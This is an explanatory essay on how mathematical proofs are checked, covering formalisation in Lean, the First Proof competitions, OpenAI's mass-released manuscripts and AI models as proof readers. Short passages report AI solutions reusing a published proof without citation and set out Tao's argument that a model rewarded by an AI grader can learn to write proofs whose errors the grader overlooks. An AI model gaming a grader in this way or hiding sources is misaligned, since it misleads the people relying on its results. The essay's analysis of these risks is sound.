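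虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains that switching to the second-generation proof would have required a great many new prerequisites and thrown away much of the work Axiom had already done. The team went to Lyons and Solomon instead. A theory that Solomon proposed in 1976 suggested another route, which led the agents to prove a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", roughly guaranteeing that certain simple groups survive when one compares particular subgroups. Together with known results, it gave the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. After the formalisation was complete, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter route by the older methods that did not need the new result.

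The specialists who trusted the classification were right about the theorem but mistaken about one of its published arguments. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, so nothing derived from it went wrong, and forty years of use hadn't exposed the flaw in its proof. The repair also depended on expertise that Smith had feared losing. Lyons and Solomon were two of the four people whose expertise was at risk in 2015, and they could still be consulted in 2026. If Axiom had started twenty years later, the agents would have found the same counterexample, but they would have had to look for a way around it without the people who knew the original proof best.

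### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

People who know an argument well can also disagree about whether it works. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. In 3 + 125 = 128, for example, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is only 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

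In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They run to hundreds of pages and use his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which relies on two decades of his earlier work. Few mathematicians had the background to read them. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes the central idea in simplified form. It connects two copies of a number system only through multiplication, using the map that raises each number to a large power N. On a logarithmic scale, this map multiplies the size h of a number by N. If one could nevertheless show that the sizes on the two sides agree up to a small error e, then Nh would be at most h + e, so h would be at most e/(N − 1). A bound of this kind on the right quantities would imply the abc conjecture.

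The dispute is about whether the two sides can be compared in this way. In 2018, Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki. They published a report arguing that the proof has a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. In their view, identifying the various copies consistently leaves only an empty inequality. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications removed distinctions on which the argument depends. Mochizuki (2025) still lists the question of identifying copies among misunderstandings in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, holds that the theory exists, but that one of the results Mochizuki built it on is too weak to supply the many distinct structures it needs.

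Mochizuki's papers passed refereeing, but that did not settle the disagreement. He was chief editor of the journal that accepted them in 2020, which belongs to his own institute, though it handled them without his involvement. It published them the following year. Most number theorists who have an opinion side with Scholze and Stix. Edward Nelson withdrew his claim about arithmetic, but Mochizuki doesn't accept that there is a flaw, and his critics think he has not answered their objections.

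Both Mochizuki and a neutral group have turned to Lean. The ZEN Mathematics Center, a Japanese research institute, runs Project LANA, which aims to formalise IUT and the field it grew out of. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of the project's members reported in July 2026 that they still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. For instance, Mochizuki's papers treat two calculations as obviously equivalent without clearly explaining why. The members don't rule out a mathematical gap or the possibility that they don't understand the theory well enough, and they suspended judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture.

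Mochizuki's own formalisation was also at an early stage in April 2026, when he divided the work into five stages and placed his group near the beginning of the first. The group's "skeletal" code, which was not ready for release, concerns the last part of the step that Scholze and Stix dispute. He says the logic of the theory is simple, and he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate that logic in a form that critics can't misread. But the skeleton treats much of the theory as black boxes. If Lean accepts it, that will show that the conclusion follows from what the boxes are supposed to contain. His group would still have to fill them, and critics could reasonably expect the difficulty to reappear there.

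A proof of the abc conjecture by some other method would not resolve the dispute either, since Mochizuki's argument could still be invalid.

### Scholze's liquid tensor experiment

Two years after the report on Mochizuki, Scholze asked for a machine check of his own work. With Dustin Clausen, he was rebuilding parts of analysis, the study of limits and continuous quantities, so that algebraic methods would apply. Everything they wanted to do with the real numbers depended on one theorem about objects they called liquid vector spaces. Scholze struggled with its proof for much of 2019 and thought it might be his most important result. In December 2020, in a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, he challenged the people working on proof assistants to formalise it.

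Scholze suspected no particular error and was almost certain that the proof was right, but he thought that wasn't enough for something so basic. He also doubted that other people would check it. Reading groups around the world were studying the new theory, but as far as he knew all of them had stopped before this proof, which was unpleasant to read. Mathematicians would then use the theorem without checking its proof, as they had with the classification, and his reputation would make them more likely to do so. He remarked that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments.

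A team led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge in Lean. By the end of May 2021, they had formalised the technical core that worried Scholze most, and they completed the full theorem in July 2022. They found only small errors, but Commelin replaced a complicated tool in the proof with a simpler one. Scholze, who answered the team's questions throughout, said he came to see that his argument worked because it turned a difficult problem about the real numbers into a better-behaved one about whole numbers.

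His request was unusual because most referees would have trusted him, yet he judged that his own word and a normal reading by others would not be enough. Commelin's team could also ask him what a step was meant to do, whereas Axiom's agents had to work from papers whose authors were mostly retired or dead.

### When careful readers are not enough

Missed errors played a part in several of these cases, but they don't explain why people couldn't reach a verdict. The Kepler panel gave up from exhaustion. Fewer and fewer people could judge the classification, while everyone else used it on trust. The mathematicians in the abc dispute have studied the same pages and remain deadlocked, and another expert's opinion wouldn't give either side a reason to concede. Better refereeing can reduce missed errors, but it does much less about these other problems. A longer review of the Kepler proof would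 have tired more people, and learning the classification from scratch takes years and requires a teacher.

Formal proofs dealt well with referees' exhaustion, and they made the classification checkable by people who could never have refereed it. But someone first had to work out each step in enough detail to write it down. The author could help with this for the Kepler conjecture and the liquid theorem. The Unbalanced Group Theorem required two veterans and a search for a new argument. For IUT, nobody outside Mochizuki's circle has yet worked out the crucial step in that much detail, so a proof checker has nothing complete to check.

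In the four cases that ended with a formal proof, the theorem was true, as most specialists had expected. This is evidence of their good judgement, but able people had already spent years on these celebrated results. The cases are weaker evidence of how well referees would judge a long proof from an AI system, which would have no author who understands it and no specialists who have already studied it at length.

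## How people check written proofs produced by AI

Mathematicians receive most AI solutions to open problems as ordinary papers, which someone has to read and check. How long this takes depends more on the form of the claim than on how well known it is. A short calculation can confirm a counterexample to a celebrated conjecture, while a specialist may need days to check the proof of a minor lemma.

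### A counterexample that anyone can compute

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One example takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Anyone who knows the output (u, v) can recover the input, because y = v and x = u − v². Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, a formula in its partial derivatives that gives the factor by which the map stretches space near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that if a map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

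On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann code, posted a counterexample found by an AI model. The counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends three different points to the same place.

To check the claim, a reader expands the determinant, confirms that everything except −2 cancels, and substitutes the three points. A computer algebra program can do all of this, and nobody has to follow the reasoning that led to the map. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that other people had verified the result and checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, agreed that the result could be checked but told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able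 to tell a story".

### Proofs that a few specialists can read

Most proofs have no shortcut for checking them, though some are very short. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes the model's correct proof as less than a page long. Jared Lichtman of Stanford read it and called it a proof from "The Book", Erdős's name for God's collection of the most elegant proofs.

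The unit-distance problem, posed by Erdős, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved this using ideas from algebraic number theory. Because the result concerns arbitrarily large sets of points, readers have to follow the argument for constructing the sets and counting the pairs, and can't confirm it by measuring distances in one picture. Nine mathematicians, rather than the usual single referee, went through the argument and published a companion paper.

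A valid proof can still come with a false claim about what is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the Manchester mathematician who maintains the Erdős problems website, had listed them as open because he didn't know of any solutions. Checking the steps of the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. Someone had to know what "open" meant on the website and recognise that the results were old.

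The need for specialist knowledge also limits who can check longer arguments. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and related software agents to produce five results about Banach spaces, with write-ups of about nine to fifty pages. The two researchers checked the proofs by reading them and corrected minor mistakes, but did not formalise them. They say they stayed within one field because a checker has to understand the definitions, the cited theorems and the local literature. They also chose which outputs to check, so the five results are weak evidence of how often the model was right. Because the researchers checked the results of their own experiment, outside readers still have a reason to check the proofs again.

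### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has produced the best evidence of what checking AI-written proofs involves. It tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but whose solutions are not yet published, so the organisers always have a correct answer for comparison.

For the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, the 11 organisers took ten lemmas from their own unpublished work and gave the public a week to prove them. *First Proof* (2026) set no formal grading scheme, and mathematicians discussed the answers on an online message board. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. OpenAI had considered one attempt likely to be correct but changed its mind after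 outside experts criticised it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). Howlett counts as many as eight problems at least partly solved, while Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, gives at least six and says that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models overstated real theorems or made a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Referees who skip routine steps could easily miss them.

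The second round was much more like journal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. One expert refereed each human solution first, and some were revised as a result. First Proof then ran four AI systems itself, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One technical failure left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days in June to grade them, without knowing which system had written each one.

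Two or three referees reviewed each solution and could rate it essentially flawless, recommend minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers told referees to treat a flaw as minor if they were so sure a competent specialist could fix it that they would not need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. An editorial board read the reports and issued a single verdict, which settled any disagreement between referees.

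On seven of the ten problems, at least one system received a passing grade (flawless or minor revisions). The best system, ProofCouncil, was a harness, meaning software that organises many calls to existing models. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus built it to have other chatbots vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, says it passed six problems, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, says "six or seven".

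The referees did not always agree. On one ProofCouncil solution, one referee saw essentially no flaws and the other wanted minor revisions because some sentences were hard to understand. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), a study of automatic proof grading, gives some idea of how common such splits were. It excluded one error-ridden system and then kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of about 30. Many of the disagreements may have been between neighbouring grades, so the referees did not necessarily dispute the validity of half the proofs.

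The third round, in October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and tested five systems. About 30 reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or more counted as correct. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used without a harness, solved seven, and the other systems solved four, three and none.

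| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the answers | Anyone in an online discussion | About 30 referees | About 30 referees |
| Best result out of ten | 6, one of them disputed | 6 | 9 |

The jump from six to nine is an imperfect measure of progress because the problems and the scoring both changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds for that reason. Still, the October set was the first in which every problem received a correct solution from at least one system.

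### What the First Proof referees noticed

A check of logical validity would have missed many of the faults the referees reported. In June, they flagged missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions. The worst case was a problem about a variant of paper Möbius bands, which Richard Schwartz of Brown University had based on his own recent theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Some of their text followed his paper line by line and reused his labels for the edges of a figure, and two of the three solutions didn't cite the paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a person had submitted it. The referees still passed all three because the mathematics was right.

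Other omissions were bad scholarly practice and also weakened the results. One problem was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about random sums holds. ProofCouncil proved it for some special values, using a tool that was essentially a case of a known conjecture, but did not recognize the connection. If it had, it could have used a published theorem to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The proof was correct, but a reader who knew that literature could see what it was missing.

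The referees also found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions justified a key claim only by "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. A drop in detail can help a referee locate an error, but the surrounding detail makes the missing step harder to find, and the referee still has to work out whether that step is true. According to Moskowitz, some correct solutions were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

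By October, the systems' citations had improved, but their writing was still poor. First Proof (2026) reports that reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose systems it tests, but unlike journals, it publishes its referee reports so outsiders can check its verdicts.

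### "Ten Advances" and its audit

First Proof could plan its reading in advance, but readers had no such preparation when OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* on 1 August 2026. The volume contains ten results on subjects from sphere packing to quantum information. In its announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 of computing. People then wrote the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the solutions, and the model afterwards formalised the results in Lean. The ten main results are proved because they have complete formal proofs, but people still needed to read the written versions.

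Sienicki and Sienicki organised a review of the volume and published an account of it in September. They drew on 18 reports covering all ten chapters, though three chapters had only one report each. They found that no confirmed error remained in any main result. The depth of checking varied a great deal. For the first chapter, a reviewer recalculated a central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not rederive every estimate behind it.

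The chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture worried the reviewers most. One of its two reviewers asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because the written proof compresses several analytic steps too heavily for the reviewer to check them independently. Neither found a false step. The formal proof settles whether the theorem holds, but it doesn't help readers learn the argument from the paper.

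The reviewers complained mainly about credit in the chapter on the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute. They thought the mathematics was right, but pointed out that the general techniques were already established and only the constructions applying them to the permanent were new.

Later research supported some of the results. One mathematician proved a stronger version of the theorem on the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. The stronger theorem implies OpenAI's if the definitions match. Another mathematician independently disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture with a single pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's result gives an infinite family. The independent disproof confirms that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't confirm everything in the chapter.

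The audit also records a mistake by its own reviewers. In the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, the Sienickis thought they had found an error in a condition about the probability of failure. The manuscript marks failure with a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about success. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could even have produced a counterexample to it, but they withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. If a human objection had automatically overruled the proof, this extraction error would have counted as a refutation.

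This audit by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki is most useful as a record of what its reviewers did and did not check. Its favourable overall verdict deserves less weight than the verdict of nine specialists reading a single proof. The Sienickis disclose that they took part in the reviews they summarise and that generative AI helped them check and write the article. They also say that the 18 reports don't represent 18 independent reviewers. Mikołaj Sienicki gives his affiliation as the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology, and Krzysztof Sienicki holds a chair of theoretical physics, so neither affiliation suggests specialist knowledge of all ten subjects.

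### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete formal proof. According to Xena, around 45 percent of the papers have some Lean code, though some of that code leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

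The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. A spokesperson quoted in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) likewise called the process iterative, as with any research manuscript.

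The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the fatal errors that somebody found in one day. The true error rate could be much higher among the papers without formal proofs, and nobody can estimate it until specialists have read a fair sample of them.

Some of the papers depend on others, which makes them harder to check. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers argues that no algorithm can decide, for any given polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. Its referee would have to read three papers or take two on trust. By contrast, a 199-page paper from the release, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, came with a formal proof. Other papers could therefore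 cite the theorem without waiting for someone to read the whole paper.

Mathematicians had mixed reactions to the amount they were given to read. The number theorist Frank Calegari published a digest of some of the results within two days. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". A group of professional mathematicians, whose Chinese name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected that mathematicians had never asked for the work. It called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted its statement.

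### The shortage of expert readers

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 722 manuscripts specialists have read since October, but First Proof's figures give a rough idea of how long checking takes. In June, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117, and nine of them took it less than six hours in total. By October, GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost only $36, but the organisers again needed thirty experts for two days.

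Roughly 420 of OpenAI's manuscripts lacked a complete formal proof. At First Proof's rate, one person would need about 640 working days, or nearly three years, to read them. This is probably a large underestimate, because in June First Proof limited each solution to a dozen pages, and its organisers already knew the answers. Experts also aren't interchangeable, and the same few may be the natural readers of several manuscripts. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) points out that the work of checking OpenAI's results falls on everyone else.

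A formal proof saves readers the longest part of this work, but they still have to compare the formal statement with the paper, look for earlier results and judge the explanation. They can do some of that without reading every line. Laboratories can also reduce this work by having AI systems look for errors before people do, as ProofCouncil does.

Some organisations have a person make the final check even when software has already checked the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a collection of unsolved problems with programs that check proposed answers. If a program accepts an AI system's answer, the group records this on the problem's page, but it adds the solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). This is manageable for a small collection, but applying the same rule to every manuscript in a release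 of 722 would leave many correct results waiting to be checked.

First Proof tried another remedy in October. An incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the score therefore reflects the burden of reading a bad proof. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted answers to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. It finished well behind ProofCouncil, but the referees had five fewer solutions to read than if it had answered every problem.

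## AI systems as readers of proofs

ProofCouncil's chatbots criticised draft proofs before any referee saw them, and any mathematician can now ask a language model to do the same for a paper. A model can read 900 pages in the time a specialist needs for a few, so AI might ease the shortage of human readers. But a model, like a referee, judges a proof by reading prose, while a proof assistant applies fixed rules to a formal proof. For that reason, *From Solvers to Research* does not give a model's critique the same standing as a proof assistant's check.

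### How a language model checks a written proof

The simplest method is to have a model read the proof once. The user supplies the theorem and the proof and asks whether every step follows, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Models generate text partly at random, so a second reading may produce a different verdict. Many users therefore run several readings and take a majority vote.

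Another method is to tell the model to assume that the proof has a gap and to find it. A second model or a person then examines each objection. The user can split a long paper into lemmas so that each reading covers only a few pages, but someone then has to check that the pieces fit together. The most useful reports name the faulty step and explain why it fails, ideally with an example that satisfies the step's assumptions and contradicts its conclusion.

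The rule for combining several readings of a proof affects which mistakes get through. Suppose, using invented figures, that one reading detects an obvious flaw 70 percent of the time and a subtle flaw 30 percent of the time, and falsely reports a flaw in 10 percent of correct proofs.

| | One reading | Majority of five | Any objection among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw noticed | 70% | 84% | Over 99% |
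| Subtle flaw noticed | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Correct proof wrongly faulted | 10% | 1% | 41% |

Voting makes the subtle flaw less likely to be caught, because most readings miss it. Acting on any objection catches most subtle flaws but also faults four correct proofs in ten, so someone has to check which objections are valid. The table's figures also depend on the five readings making their mistakes independently. A model that misinterprets a definition once will probably do so again, which would make five readings little better than one.

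### Tests against human graders

The largest tests use competition problems, which people can mark fairly quickly. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people marked correct or incorrect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, matched the human verdict about 85 percent of the time with one reading and about 88 percent with a majority vote of five readings. Human markers agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time. If errors had been independent across readings, the vote would have matched about 97 percent of the time, so the small gain suggests that the model repeatedly misjudged the same proofs.

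A grader can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and still be counted as right. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by testing whether a grader can find the wrong steps in AI solutions to recent, difficult problems. People spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. The researchers tested 29 AI graders, and with a few exceptions, the open ones did worse than the proprietary ones.

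An agreement rate doesn't show how many errors a grader misses. A grader might agree with the experts on 88 of 100 proofs, half of which are flawed. If all 12 disagreements are correct proofs that the grader rejected, every proof it approves is correct. If all 12 are flawed proofs that it approved, nearly a fifth of its 62 approvals are wrong. An editor who wants to rely on approvals needs to know the mix of these two kinds of disagreement, which may change with the subject and the length of the proof.

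Both studies are more than a year old, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Testing the new models on research proofs is harder because experts are scarce and don't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, the 2026 grading study that reused First Proof's solutions, had only 16 on which the referees agreed, so one changed verdict moves the agreement rate by about six percentage points. Selecting for agreement also excludes the disputed proofs, on which an editor would most want another opinion.

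ProofCouncil's June result is indirect evidence that AI vetting misses faults. Chatbots had already vetted its answers, yet the human referees passed its work on only six of the ten problems.

### The Masullo draft

The best-known case of AI reading concerns a proof written entirely by a person. Alessandro Masullo began working on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of related functions, as a graduate student at Stanford about twelve years ago. His supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript closely for months when Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft the same day. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good" and cited his faith in Conrad's judgement. He and Conrad had hoped to bring Masullo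 to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough people before announcing anything.

APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) explains Masullo's strategy. A formula by André Weil equates a sum over primes with a sum over the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about. In 1998, Alain Connes recast it as a trace formula, an infinite-dimensional analogue of summing a matrix's diagonal, but his version worked only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo wanted to extend it to all primes by showing that all but finitely many contribute nothing. He then planned to measure functions so coarsely that only zeros inside a narrow strip would register, and to shrink the strip to the line where the zeros are supposed to lie.

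According to IANS (2026), readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours, and Vakil said these would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof. The mathematician John Baez collected some of the reports on his blog. 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) summarises them: a key calculation might be wrong, an inference did not hold, and the part that should give the final conclusion contained only placeholders.

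Anyone can confirm the last of these by opening the file. The section on page 514 that should assemble the contributions of the separate primes contains only a heading and a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long and has footnotes with reminders to state and prove the main theorem. A later chapter cites a bound from a theorem that the draft never states. A reader on the forum LessWrong went through the whole manuscript quickly with AI tools and concluded that the first six chapters were mostly written out and that the formula for individual primes looked like a real contribution. The reader thought the missing step for all primes was nearly as hard as the hypothesis itself. APPSO also points to a theorem about the remaining primes that is stated without specifying which values the symbol v covers.

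Masullo said in a statement that the draft was in no condition to submit or circulate, that he had planned about a year of revision and that he was well aware of many errors. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) adds that Conrad also knew of scattered gaps. By 25 November, Conrad had told reporters that the manuscript was undergoing major revision, according to 财联社. He did not say publicly which of the reported errors he had confirmed or which were new to him. Alpöge's proof does not establish Masullo's full claim, because its generalised version covers a narrower family of functions.

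Vakil had asked for quick checking, and the case shows how quickly readers with AI help can turn a hopeful announcement into a list of specific places to check, even in a manuscript that very few people could referee. It doesn't show that AI readers found in hours what experts had missed for months. Conrad was helping an author finish a proof, and he may already have had some of these faults on his list. Nobody has published a count of the AI reports that turned out to be mistaken.

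### Shared blind spots and checkable objections

An AI system's approval of an AI-written proof is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system that wrote the proof and the one that checked it may have learned the same mistakes. The Aschbacher–Smith lemma, false as stated, remained in the literature for about twenty years. An AI author trained on that literature could cite the lemma, and an AI reader trained on it could recognise the citation and accept it. Using a different company's model helps only partly, since companies train their models on much of the same mathematics. A second AI reader, like a second human referee, adds confidence only to the extent that it catches flaws the first one missed.

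The author and the reader of a proof are often the same model. Anthropic has published the record of a session in which Claude worked on a proof, and the "referees" it mentions were other copies of Claude. Claude also wrote the explanatory notes on the record afterwards. The notes cite numbered messages where a reader can check the facts, but the record omits Claude's private reasoning and shows only how long each silent interval lasted. Criticism from copies of the same model can still improve a proof a great deal before anyone else reads it, but it shouldn't be counted as an outside opinion.

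Training may make the problem worse. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that generative AI optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory answer, and is therefore unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. If developers reward a model for proofs that an AI grader accepts, the model can learn to write correct proofs or proofs whose errors the grader overlooks, and the grader's approval does not distinguish between the two.

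The main reply is that people don't have to trust an AI reader's objections, because they can check them. If a model reports that a lemma fails for a particular small group, an algebraist can test the lemma on that group without reading the rest of the paper or knowing which model found the failure or how it was trained. An approval doesn't identify a single step to check. To confirm that a 200-page proof has no errors, a person would have to read all 200 pages, so the AI reading would have saved no work.

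This asymmetry is large for counterexamples and smaller for other objections. A model may flag a step as insufficiently justified, and a specialist may need days to decide whether the author left out something routine or something false. False alarms take as much expert time to resolve as genuine errors. The Sienickis withdrew their mistaken objection to the quantum chapter after just looking at the typeset page, but checking a suspected error in a long estimate would take much more work.

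AI readers are better suited to finding errors in proofs than to certifying that proofs are correct. A person can check an error that a model reports, so the report can be useful even if the model is often wrong. A model's failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct only if the model usually finds errors of the relevant kind, and nobody has measured how often models do this for long research proofs.

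### Using AI readers before human referees

Editors have good reason to want help sorting submissions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI, and the real share is probably higher. Johannes Schmitt co-authored the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI signed by thousands of mathematicians. He told the magazine that some people post long technical manuscripts in fields other than their own, and that these manuscripts show the signs of bad AI writing but don't mention AI.

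Tao suggests that journals could screen submissions automatically, much as they do for plagiarism. His filters would flag papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, saving experts' attention for the rest. He expects the filters to be controversial and doesn't regard passing one as a substitute for acceptance by the mathematical community. An AI system could raise any of these flags without ruling that a theorem is true. An editor could also easily confirm that a reference is missing, a common fault in First Proof's June solutions.

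A filter that also looked for errors could save much more time. Suppose 300 of 1,000 submissions are correct and, as in the single-reading figures used above for obvious flaws, the filter catches 70 percent of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct ones. Referees would then receive 480 papers instead of 1,000, and 56 percent of those would be correct instead of 30 percent. The 210 flawed papers that got through would have errors that are hard for a model to see, and possibly for a person too. A referee who read less carefully because a paper had passed the filter would miss more of these errors.

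The 30 correct papers that the filter flagged raise a question of fairness. Established authors can write to an editor they know, but an unknown author whose paper is rejected by software may have no one to appeal to. A model trained on existing arguments is also most likely to make mistakes on unusual ones. A journal could limit the harm by sending each flag to the author as a question about the exact step in doubt, which the author could answer before an editor decided anything. This would use up some of the time the filter was meant to save, though authors would do most of the extra work.

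Authors can also run the same software. This is useful when they use it to correct real mistakes, and the Leiden Declaration asks authors to make reviewers' work easier. But someone who doesn't understand an AI-written proof can keep asking a model to revise it until the software flags no more errors, without knowing whether the revisions removed the errors or only hid them. Journals could respond by keeping their filters private or changing them often, but that would make it harder for honest authors to know what to fix.

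Human referees can use the same tools less formally. The declaration, as quoted by Tao, tells reviewers to follow their publisher's guidelines, be open about any use of AI and take responsibility for any significant recommendation. A referee therefore has to check a model's objection before passing it on, and would have to read the proof before passing on a model's approval.

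## How a proof checker works and how it can fail

Mathematicians accept a theorem because its proof passes Lean's checks, though they wouldn't accept one based only on a language model's output. The difference comes from Lean's design, particularly its kernel.

### From source code to a checked proof

In his talks, de Moura uses the theorem that 3 is odd as an example. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof has to supply such a k, called a witness. In Lean, the theorem and its proof fit on one line, which contains the statement, the witness 1, and a call to a tactic (a program that constructs part of a proof) to show that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

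A part of Lean called the elaborator then translates the line into the plainer language that the kernel reads. It fills in what the author left out, such as which number system the 3 belongs to, and runs the tactic. The result is a proof term, an expression that contains the whole argument. For harder theorems, a tactic may run a long search or call other software. Users don't have to trust the elaborator or the tactics, because the kernel checks the term they produce.

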